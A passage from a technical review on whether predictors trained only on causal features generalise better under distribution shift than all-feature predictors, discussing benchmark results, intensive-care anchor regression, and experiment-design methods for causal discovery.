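For each feature set, they trained 12 kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks. Where a task had at least two large training domains, they trained 23 kinds, including five designed to find causal or invariant relationships. They ran 50 trials of each kind with different settings and kept the version that was most accurate on held-out data from the training domains. The main results are based on about 42,000 models.

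### What they found

Models trained on the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those trained on the smaller causal set in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the models trained on causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

The margins differ greatly between tasks. For income, the best and worst feature sets are about 20 percentage points apart in New England. For diabetes they are about one point apart, and none scored much above 56% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without the diagnosis. A constant guess scores 50% on this measure. For high lead levels in children's blood, every set scored about 50%. That task cannot show whether causal or all-feature models predict better, so "16 out of 16" includes ties that carry little information.

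Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy each model lost when moved to the new domain. The all-feature models lost significantly less than the causal ones in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one, death in hospital, where they predicted survival for nearly everyone. A constant prediction can lose little accuracy simply because the proportion of deaths is similar in both domains.

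Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Used alone, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in training and sometimes did extremely badly in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but the same thing happens in the skin-cancer system, where a child of Y can fail badly alone and still be safe alongside the parents. Predicting Y from the symptom X4 alone gives (3/4)X4, with training risk 0.75. When both causes, X1 and X2, rise by t, Y and X4 rise by 2t but the prediction rises by only 1.5t, so the risk becomes 0.75 + t²/4. If X1 and X2 are added as predictors, the risk is 1/2 at every t.

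### How the discovery algorithms fared

Nastl and Hardt also let algorithms choose the causes. Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP) could run on six tasks, with these results:

- In four tasks it rejected every feature set.
- For voting, it returned no features.
- For unemployment, it returned a person's relationship to the head of the household and a measure of recent work, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of unemployment.

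The PC algorithm selected parents in four of the 14 tasks it was run on. FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden variables, selected a parent in only one. Both selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, the reverse of the expert judgement. Predictors that used the algorithms' selected features always did worse than predictors that used the arguably causal features.

At the 5% level, ICP rejected every set in four of the six tasks. If its premises held, it would do so in at most one task in 20, and four such rejections in six independent tasks would have a probability below 1 in 10,000. So at least one premise probably fails in several tasks, unless ICP's regression model fits these outcomes badly. However, the income test has more than 100,000 cases, so ICP can detect departures from its premises that are too small to matter for prediction.

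### What the checks on feature labels rule out

Since the expert labels could be wrong, Nastl and Hardt tested how much one mistake would matter. They removed one feature at a time from each causal set and, where practical, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal sets, which gave 192 altered feature sets. In all but one case, removing a feature from the causal set did not produce a better predictor than using all features. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set left accuracy in the new domain about the same or improved it.

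These checks rule out the possibility that one wrongly included feature kept the causal set from outperforming the full set. They are weaker evidence about several errors at once. To cover those, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random feature sets for each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two tasks with 7,491 features. Only a few of these sets significantly beat the full set, all in the same exceptional task.

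A random search is less likely to find a winning feature set when winning depends on more features. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be included or excluded. If winning requires the right choice on seven particular features, 500 draws have a 98% chance of including such a set. The chance falls to 39% for ten features and to under 2% for fifteen. The search could easily have missed a stable set that depends on many correct choices. It also used only four kinds of model, with ten trials each.

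Reweighting or removing the recorded features does not help if an important causal parent is missing from the data.

The exception is a task from the online learning tool ASSISTments, where the aim is to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly. The domains are schools, and removing the feature for the skill the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new schools. The skill tested is clearly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, but the mix of skills differs sharply between the training schools and the new ones. A model probably cannot learn much about skills that its training schools seldom practised, which is the extrapolation problem from the first section.

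### Parents missing from the causal sets

Nastl and Hardt say their findings challenge the realism of causal theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. Several assumptions could be failing, and the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

The strict causal sets leave out many real causes by design. For death in hospital, the set contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with no vital signs or laboratory results. For diabetes, it excludes obesity. A predictor that uses such a set resembles the parent predictor that missed X2, which was the mistake with the lowest break-even error rate in the earlier calculations. The strict sets' worse performance is therefore good evidence against discarding every feature whose causal role is uncertain, but weak evidence about predictors that use all the true parents.

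The arguably causal sets are a fairer test of that idea, but they often contain almost all the features. They include more than 80% of the features in seven of the 16 tasks, and 39 of 40 in the sepsis task. In 15 tasks, the loss of accuracy in a new domain was indistinguishable between models trained on these sets and models trained on all features.

Non-causal features can also stand in for causes that are missing from the data. Nastl and Hardt removed these features one at a time and found several whose removal significantly lowered accuracy in the new domain. For predicting income, they included marital status and insurance through an employer, and for predicting high blood pressure, the state where a person lives. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these features reflect a person's economic and social circumstances, which the surveys measure only partly. In the skin-cancer system, X4 likewise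 made up for the missing X2.

### Hidden common causes and a changing outcome

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply to the study in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They argue that it compared sets of observed features, not the true mechanism of Y, so hidden common causes that differ between domains could have made even the recorded causes unstable predictors of Y. *When Shift Happens* (2025) gives the same explanation in its subtitle, "Confounding Is to Blame". The ICP results fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because a missing parent that shifts or a change in the mechanism of Y would cause the same rejections.

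The mechanism of Y may well change in some tasks. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect an effect to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. As the first section showed, such a change favours the all-feature predictor, because the children of Y respond to it.

Another problem arises in the task of predicting public health insurance, where the training domain contains people without a disability and the new domain contains people with one. The causal features include difficulty seeing and difficulty remembering, which count as disabilities, so they can hardly have varied in training and no model could learn their effect. Disability may also directly affect entitlement to public insurance. This split therefore violates the conditions for the parent predictor to do well, even if every label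 is right.

### Were the labels wrong?

Machlanski and colleagues examined *concept shift*, a change between domains in how a feature relates to Y, in the income, public insurance and voting data sets, the three with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors. Nastl and Hardt had measured this shift for individual features after finishing their main experiments. Many features labelled causal had the largest shifts, including place of birth and race for income, while many non-causal features had almost none. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some causal labels are wrong or that unmeasured variables interfere.

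A third explanation is possible, because causal theory implies stability given all the parents together, not given each one separately. In the skin-cancer system, when X2 rises by t, the average of Y at any fixed value of X1 also rises by t. A measure based on X1 alone would therefore indicate a concept shift, even though X1 is a true parent and the mechanism of Y has not changed. The pattern still helps explain the result, because stable non-causal features give an all-feature model reliable extra information, but it cannot show which labels are mistaken.

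### Were the shifts too mild?

The parent predictor's guarantee concerns the worst case, but each task has only one new domain, often a neighbouring population. To study the effect of shift size, Nastl and Hardt simulated systems with causes, effects and hidden common causes, and shifted one part at a time by up to ten standard deviations of its noise. Using only the causal features was more accurate than using all the features only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

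Machlanski and colleagues give a smaller example. The outcome is

Y = aX + s(b·R) + noise

where X is the causal feature, R is a group of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the new domain, the all-feature predictor wins. With s = −1, the causal predictor wins.

Suppose X and R are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and b·R contributes variance B. The causal predictor then has risk 1 + s²B and the all-feature predictor has risk 1 + (1 − s)²B. The causal predictor is better only when s is below 1/2, so the relationship with R must have lost more than half its strength. The example is a slightly odd defence of causal features because R appears in the equation for Y. Changing s therefore changes the mechanism of Y, which causal theory assumes is fixed.

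Mild shifts in the non-causal features are probably a large part of the explanation, since adding anti-causal features helped in all five tasks where experts could identify them. The populations did differ, though: the income models lost several points of accuracy in New England, and Nastl and Hardt found some change in the relation between features and outcome in every task. The shifts that matter are those that act on the children of Y, and the benchmark was not designed to include them.

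The comparison also omits the stable blanket, which lies between the proposed causes and the full set. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) describes a common medical case where the stable set is the full set. A disease affects a heart recording, and body weight affects both the disease and the recording. If only the distribution of body weight shifts, the distribution of the disease given the recording alone is not stable, but its distribution given both the recording and body weight is.

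In the training data for one of their simulated versions, 40% of patients have the weight-like risk factor. From their equations, the best predictor using only this causal parent is right 84% of the time there, and the best predictor using both features is right 93% of the time. If the share of patients with the risk factor rises to 90%, these figures become 89% and 99%. The all-feature predictor is more accurate in both domains, as it was in Nastl and Hardt's study, but for a reason that causal theory predicts. Blaas and colleagues add that if the risk factor is associated with the disease only through a hidden cause, including it can make the predictor less robust.

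### Intensive care: a small gain from leaning towards stability

The largest test on medical data used anchor regression, which keeps every feature. Londschien and colleagues fitted it, and a version built from decision trees, to intensive-care records with 100 to 200 features per task. The databases came from the United States, Europe and China, and differed in equipment, prescribing habits and the patients they included. The anchor was the database a patient came from, so the method penalised models whose average error varied between databases.

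They predicted each of six main databases from the other five. They then used all six to predict three databases chosen in advance as especially different, including a Chinese children's hospital. One outcome was the blood level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours later. Compared with ordinary training of the same model, the penalty had these effects in the new databases:

- The tree version lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in the children's hospital.
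- The linear version lowered it by about 1–3% in three databases, including the children's hospital.
- For predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours, the tree version improved a standard score for rare events by about 1% in some databases and about 4% in the children's hospital.

To judge whether a 1% gain matters, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. In several databases the penalty roughly doubled that number, so a gain that looks small can be equivalent to doubling the local data. The penalty mattered less by this measure for the children's hospital, where very few local patients are enough to match the external model.

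These gains depend on choosing the penalty λ well, which Londschien and colleagues found difficult. Leaving out one training database at a time usually selected a λ between 0 and 3, which was reasonable for the main databases but too small for the three most different ones. Setting λ from prior knowledge of the shift is also difficult, because the best λ for the linear model fell about tenfold whenever they made its ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger. The differences in error between hospitals were far larger than the gains from the method.

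The method was more robust to other violations. The theory requires an anchor that nothing else in the system affects. Diagnosis codes, which staff usually assign at the end of the patient's stay, clearly fail this condition, but the method still helped when they were the anchor.

The study by Londschien and colleagues is good evidence for reducing the weight of unstable relationships, but not for using only the causal parents, which they did not test.

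### Engineered shifts and changes over time

Causal methods do better when the researchers create the shift. In the light-tunnel test by Kostin and colleagues, a deliberate change of setting caused a strong shift, and the all-feature predictor did worst. However, their gene-activity experiment used no causal knowledge.

*Causally-Guided Automated Feature Engineering with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a system that uses an approximate causal graph as a hint when it builds new features from old ones. The system is also called CAFE but is unrelated to the two methods of that name described earlier. Under artificial shifts that left the causal mechanisms unchanged, its performance fell three to four times less than that of the strongest competing methods, which build features from correlations. A model whose performance falls less can still have a higher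 error after the shift if it was worse to begin with.

The same system also kept 91.4–95.2% of its original performance under three natural shifts in American census data: from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. In two of these shifts, one competing method did worse than a model trained on the raw features. This suggests that features built from correlations can reduce performance, but not that dropping raw non-causal features would help.

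Evidence from hospital data over time is mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proposes cDEEP, a network that takes only causal variables as inputs. One test trained it on patients admitted before 2014 and applied it to later ones. Across the paper's tests on shifted data, a version with all the variables did even better than the causal version. This result is fairly persuasive because it goes against the paper's own theory and proposal.

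Nastl and Hardt point to a more promising case, in which Nestor and colleagues trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. After the hospital changed its record-keeping software in 2008, models trained on the raw data became much less accurate, while models whose inputs grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity stayed surprisingly accurate. Nastl and Hardt say this could support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But the grouping corrected for a change in how staff recorded the data, and it didn't require deciding which variables cause death.

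### How little of this tests hedging over graphs

None of these studies averages predictions over a graph posterior and measures the error in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt's experts gave each feature one label, and their study comes closest to allowing for uncertainty by using causal sets of two sizes. The five causal training methods, which look for relationships that hold across training domains, never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Those results are evidence about looking for invariance, not about weighing several possible graphs.

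If no random feature set significantly beats the full set, a method that chooses among such sets can at best match the all-feature predictor, and it risks choosing a worse set. Averaging could still help, but Nastl and Hardt did not test it.

The direct evidence elsewhere is just as limited. In the light-tunnel tests, stabilised regression had only one feature set left, so it had nothing to average, and the aggregation procedure of Kostin and colleagues needed labelled cases from the new domain.

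The ASSISTments task suggests why those labels matter. The skill a question tests is a cause of the answer, so if the graph were correct and the shift set unknown, every candidate feature set built from the graph would include skill. But the sets that did better in the new schools left skill out. A few labelled answers from those schools could have shown this, but only if the candidates also included sets that the causal graph would exclude.

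## Experiments that settle the uncertainty that matters for prediction

Labelled cases from a new domain show which feature set works there, but only after someone has recorded outcomes there. An analyst who can set variables by experiment can settle some doubts about the graph earlier. Experiments take time and money, so the analyst has to decide which doubt to settle first.

### How setting a variable reveals an arrow

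Suppose an experimenter assigns the values of X2 at random, as a clinical trial assigns a treatment. The assignment replaces X2's own equation, so nothing else in the system affects X2. If Y still depends on X2, then X2 is a cause of Y. If the two are dependent in ordinary data but not in the experiment, and no hidden variable affects both, the arrow runs from Y to X2.

An experimenter doesn't need full control over a variable to orient its causal links. Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler (2023), in *Meek Separators and Their Applications in Targeted Causal Discovery*, note that changing a variable's mechanism without cutting it off from its causes orients the same links as full control would. Encouraging patients to take a drug can therefore be enough to orient the drug's links.

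Setting a variable in an experiment reveals the direction of every link attached to it, and sometimes of other links too. In the three-variable chain, if X1 turns out to cause Y, then Y must cause X2, because the data rule out X1 and X2 both causing Y.

### What each experiment on the chain reveals

Suppose the three equivalent graphs of the chain (X1 → Y → X2, X1 ← Y → X2 and X1 ← Y ← X2) are equally likely, and only the mechanism of X2 will shift in the new domain. The analyst can run only one experiment, with enough cases to give a clear answer.

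*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, so two equally likely options amount to one bit. The value of an experiment is the expected fall in entropy. For the whole graph, the calculation goes as follows:

1. With three equally likely graphs, the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.
2. If the analyst sets X1, Y responds with probability 1/3. Only the first graph allows this, so no uncertainty remains.
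3. With probability 2/3, Y does not respond. The other two graphs remain, with an entropy of 1 bit.
4. The expected remaining entropy is 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 bits, so the experiment gives 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits.

The chain is symmetric, so setting X2 also gives 0.92 bits. Someone who wants the whole graph has no reason to prefer either experiment.

The choice of predictor depends only on whether X2 is a cause or an effect of Y. X2 is a cause in one of the three graphs, so the entropy of this question is 0.92 bits. Setting X2 always answers it, a gain of 0.92 bits. Setting X1 answers it only if Y responds. With probability 2/3, Y does not respond, and the two remaining graphs disagree about X2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected gain from setting X1 is therefore 0.92 − 0.67 = 0.25 bits.

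| Variable set | Bits about the whole graph | Bits about whether X2 is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| X2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Y | 1.58 | 0.92 |

Setting the outcome Y would reveal the whole graph, because X1 and X2 respond only if they are effects of Y. But in most prediction problems nobody can set Y.

After the X2 experiment, two graphs may remain, one where X1 causes Y and one where Y causes X1. A second experiment could separate them, but it would not change the predictor, because predicting from X1 alone is safe under both graphs.

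Even the 0.25 bits from X1 can be useless for prediction. The next table gives the expected risk in the new domain for an analyst who knows the size of the shift, t, in advance and picks the best of the four feature sets after seeing the experiment's result.

| Shift t | No experiment | Set X1 | Set X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
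| 5 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.83 |

At t = 1, using both features is best under all three graphs, so no experiment helps. At t = 3 and t = 5, the analyst would choose X1 alone without an experiment and would still choose it after either result of the X1 experiment, which therefore has no value. Only the X2 experiment can change the choice, and its value grows with the shift.

### Why learning the whole graph wastes experiments

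The number of wasted experiments grows with the number of variables. Suppose every pair of n variables is linked and the data determine none of the directions. Shiragur and colleagues point out that confirming the whole graph then takes n/2 experiments, or ten for 20 variables, while a single experiment can orient one chosen link.

Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, remark that for prediction in new distributions it is enough to learn how the outcome Y relates to the other variables. An analyst who knows what may shift needs to settle only the links between Y and the features that may shift, along with any links that determine what lies downstream of those features. A feature whose mechanism stays fixed is usually safe to keep whether it is a cause or an effect of Y, as X4 was in the skin-cancer system.

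Finding the right experiments is harder when the graph isn't known in advance. Choo and Shiragur construct systems in which one experiment would be enough for someone who already knew the graph to confirm the links in question. Without that knowledge, any search needs, in the worst case, almost as many experiments as there are variables in the smallest set that touches every one of those links.

Choosing experiments partly at random avoids this worst case on average. Shiragur and colleagues prove that every system has one or two variables that, once set, split the undetermined links into separate groups, each containing at most half the variables. Their algorithm finds such variables, discards the groups that contain no link of interest, and repeats. The expected number of experiments is at most the minimum possible multiplied by a factor that grows with log n × log w, where w is the size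 of the largest set of variables that are all linked to one another. In simulations where the goal was to determine all links within three steps of a chosen variable, the algorithm needed fewer experiments than learning the full graph or picking variables at random.

These guarantees assume that there are no hidden common causes and that every experiment gives a definite answer. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (2023) gives a related result for finding only the parents of an outcome. Under certain conditions on the graph, the expected number of experiments is proportional to the number of parents times a power of log n.

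### Active Invariant Causal Prediction

Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP) often returns too few parents because the mechanisms of the others never shifted in training. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, use experiments to create the missing shifts. Their method, A-ICP, aims to find all the parents of Y in as few experiments as possible without losing ICP's limit on false parents. It works in rounds:

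1. Set one variable and collect a sample, which counts as a new domain.
2. Run ICP on all the data so far, testing only the feature sets that passed in the previous round. A set that has failed stays unstable however many domains follow.
3. Use the accepted sets to choose the next variable.

Each round's tests use level α/T to keep the overall chance of a false parent below α after T rounds. With α = 10% and 50 rounds, that level is 0.2%.

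The third step can use any combination of three rules:

- **Markov rule.** Set only variables in the estimated Markov blanket of Y.
- **Empty-set rule.** If the distribution of Y in the latest experiment matches the ordinary data, the variable is not a direct or indirect cause, so never set it again.
- **Ratio rule.** Skip, for this round, any feature that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets. Every cause of Y, direct or indirect, appears in at least half of the stable sets.

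All three rules also skip features that already appear in every accepted set. A-ICP then picks at random among the variables that remain.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml first tested the method without sampling error, on 1,000 simulated linear systems of 15 variables. The Markov and ratio rules together found the parents in the fewest experiments. In 405 of the systems, the blanket contained only the parents, so the ratio rule could not help.

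The next simulations used 300 systems of 12 variables, with 10, 100 or 1,000 cases per experiment. The empty-set rule did well at every sample size. The Markov rule found parents quickly at first and then stalled, because the estimated blanket sometimes omitted a parent and the method kept repeating uninformative experiments. Random choice was slow but came close to finding every parent by 50 experiments. The interventions were strong, moving a variable's mean to 10 when the noise in each equation had variance at most 1. With a mean of 5 and ten cases per experiment, the empty-set rule no longer found all the parents within 50 rounds and ended up behind random choice. It had probably discarded real parents whose effects were too weak to detect.

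### When the aim is prediction instead of causes

A-ICP treats an experiment on a parent as the most informative kind. For prediction, an experiment on an unstable child can be worth more.

In the skin-cancer system, A-ICP has to set both X1 and X2 before it can return them. All four features are in the Markov blanket, and with perfect tests the ratio rule never excludes any of them. Choosing among the four at random without repeats therefore takes 3.3 experiments on average. This gives the parent predictor, which has risk 1.

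Suppose the analyst expects X3 to shift and sets X3 once. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues keeps the most predictive accepted set, so it selects {X1, X2, X4}, with risk 1/2. If X4 may shift as well, a second experiment on X4 leaves {X1, X2} as the most predictive accepted set, so the analyst has found the parents without setting either of them. Under the empty-set rule, both experiments would count as failures.

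If the aim is still to find the parents, Nguyen and Sabuncu's method can also require fewer experiments than ICP. A single experiment on a common cause of the parents can be enough, whereas ICP may need as many experiments as there are variables.

### Scoring experiments by the question

The calculation of bits on the chain is a small case of Bayesian experimental design. Agrawal, Squires and colleagues (2019), in *ABCD-Strategy*, apply it to any chosen feature of the graph, such as the parents of one variable or everything downstream of a gene. Their method chooses the experiments that give the most expected information about that feature, given a fixed number of cases and rounds:

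1. Resample the data many times, infer a graph from each sample, and weight the graphs by their posterior probability.
2. For each possible experiment, simulate results from each graph and compute how much they would reduce the entropy of the chosen feature.
3. Add experiments to the round one case at a time, always taking the most informative one. The method can choose the same experiment repeatedly if more cases are worth more than a new variable.

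When the goal is to learn the whole graph, Agrawal and colleagues prove that step 3 achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of their approximate score. They conjecture that the same bound holds for other goals.

On a long chain, the method finds the direction of the arrows by bisection. A chain of 11 variables has 11 equivalent graphs, one for each possible starting variable, and an entropy of 3.46 bits. Setting the middle variable leaves at most five graphs and reduces the entropy by 1.35 bits on average, while setting an end variable reduces it by 0.44. The formula printed for this example uses the wrong number of remaining graphs, but the midpoint is still the best choice. In 50 simulations of such chains with 30 cases, the method reduced the entropy substantially every time, while a typical run of random experiments barely reduced it.

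Agrawal and colleagues also asked which genes lie downstream of a chosen gene in a simulated ten-gene network. They had 16 observational samples and two from each experiment. The results varied a lot, but for several central genes the method did better than choosing experiments at random.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml compared Agrawal and colleagues' method with A-ICP on 100 systems of 12 variables. Each method had to find the parents of Y from 1,000 ordinary cases and ten more per experiment. Agrawal and colleagues' method was more accurate in the first few experiments, but it still reported false parents after 50. A-ICP often returned no parents at first, but it kept false parents below the 10% limit throughout and eventually recovered nearly all the true ones. The better method for prediction depends on whether missing a true parent or including a false one does more harm. In the skin-cancer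 system at large shifts, missing X2 did more harm than adding X3.

In *Active Bayesian Causal Inference*, Toth, Lorch and colleagues (2022) choose experiments to learn about the graph or anything else that a full causal model determines, such as the effect of one variable on another. Their method keeps a joint posterior over graphs and mechanisms. For each experiment, it chooses which variable to set, and to what value, to learn the most about the question. They simulated a case with five observational samples and three samples per experiment, where the question was how setting one variable affects another. The method answered this question best when it chose experiments specifically for it, and second best when it chose them to learn the full model.

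Both methods choose only the next experiment or round. Zhang, Dong and Huan (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, plan a whole sequence. They use thousands of simulated systems to train one neural network to choose experiments and another to answer the question from the results. After training, choosing an experiment takes a single pass through the first network.

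In a six-variable example with a known graph, a design aimed at all the model's parameters gave more information about the parameters than the question-based design did, but much less about the effect of interest. On simulated bacterial gene networks of ten genes, the question-based design matched the others for the first three experiments and then outperformed them. Zhang and colleagues assume no hidden causes, and they have not yet tested the method on real experiments. The method also depends on the real system resembling the simulated ones.

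None of these three papers uses prediction in a new domain as its question, though their methods would allow it. For the chain, the question would be whether X2 causes Y. More generally, an analyst could ask which feature set has the lowest risk, or score experiments directly by expected risk, as in the second chain table.

### Variables that nobody can set

No one can assign a patient's age or most diseases. If X2 in the chain is such a variable, setting X1 still settles the question with probability 1/3. Toth and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the methods could not set the variable whose effect they had to estimate. Every method found the task harder, but from about ten experiments onwards the question-based design clearly outperformed the others.

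The analyst usually can't set the outcome Y either, though doing so would orient every link at Y in one experiment. Instead, the analyst may have to set each neighbour whose link to Y has an unknown direction, one at a time. If these neighbours have no links to one another, at most one can be a parent of Y, since two would have been detectable from observational data. The search can therefore stop once the analyst finds that parent.

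Some experiments accidentally change the outcome's mechanism, which makes ICP fail. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023), in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, simulated 200 data sets with five domains of 300 cases each, in which only the outcome's mechanism changed. ICP never found the exact parents. Its output contained no false parents in 30.5% of the data sets, compared with the 95% its guarantee would require.

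One alternative uses a child of Y with a fixed mechanism. Suppose Y = bX1 + U_Y and X2 = Y + U2, where b differs between domains and the noise terms have variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both features is (bX1 + X2)/2, which changes with b. But the best prediction of X2 from X1 is bX1, which the analyst can learn in any domain without labels for Y. The best prediction of Y is always the average of bX1 and X2, so the analyst can compute it in a new domain without labels there.

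Du and colleagues search for relations of this kind and count how often each feature appears in the part that predicts the child. In about 80% of the simulations, the true parents appeared more often than every other feature. The method requires that every parent's effect on Y change between domains, and that at least one child's mechanism stay the same. In a set of protein measurements, the known parent of one protein appeared most often with 200 to 600 cases per domain, but not with 700.

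### Experiments that alter more than intended

A drug meant to change X2 may also change X1. If the true graph is X1 → Y → X2, the change in X1 will change Y, and an analyst who overlooks the drug's effect on X1 will wrongly conclude that X2 causes Y. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) studies this problem.

Testing feature sets for stability largely avoids the mistake, because the test doesn't require knowing which variables the experiment changed. If the drug moves both X1 and X2, the only stable set is {X1} under the forward chain, {X2} under the backward chain, and the empty set if Y causes both. The side effect helps here, because one experiment now separates all three graphs. Gamella and Heinze-Deml note that A-ICP can also use older data in which nobody knows what changed, as long as the mechanism of Y stayed the same. Their empty-set rule is less robust to side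 effects, because it attributes each result to the variable the experimenter meant to set.

### Paying for experiments

Some variables cost much more to set than others. Given a supposed graph, Choo and Shiragur's algorithm finds experiments that would confirm the chosen links while keeping a combined measure of money spent and number of experiments close to the minimum. Setting several variables at once reduces the number of experiments. For example, if confirming the links takes six experiments on single variables, two or three are enough when each experiment can set up to three variables.

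*Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes earlier designs that allow for hidden common causes and approximately minimise the total cost of learning which variables are upstream of which. The number of cases also matters. *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (2024) proposes a method for discrete variables that updates its choice of experiment as results arrive and stops at a chosen level of confidence. The method learns the whole graph, so it can still use cases on links that don't affect the predictor.

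### An experiment or a few labelled cases

In the chain, a few cases from the new domain can show whether X2 is a cause or an effect of Y, as the X2 experiment does. The all-feature predictor is too high by t/2 on average if X2 is an effect, and right on average if X2 is a cause. Telling these apart with 95% probability takes about 22/t² labelled cases, or 22 at t = 1, six at t = 2 and one at t = 5. Checking the mean of X1 in unlabelled cases also works, but takes about three times as many cases.

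By comparison, an experiment that randomises X2 over its usual range needs about 13 cases to detect its effect on Y with 95% probability, whatever the value of t. So once a large shift has happened, labelling needs fewer cases. The experiment is useful before the shift, and its result also applies to later domains in which X2 shifts by a different amount.

Sometimes the analyst needs the size of an effect as well as its direction. In the one-feature example with a possible hidden cause, the right prediction depends on γ, the true effect of X on Y, which ordinary data cannot determine. An experiment that sets X can estimate γ directly, but a shift of size t in X multiplies any error in the estimate by t. If the noise variance is 1 and X is randomised with variance 1, estimating γ from n experimental cases adds about t²/n to the risk. With 100 cases and t = 5, that is 0.25, whereas correcting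 the intercept with 100 labelled cases from the new domain adds only about 0.01.

An experiment in the training domain also cannot show which mechanisms will shift later, or whether the mechanism of Y will be one of them. If the mechanism of Y does shift, measuring the resulting error directly would require labelled cases from the new domain.
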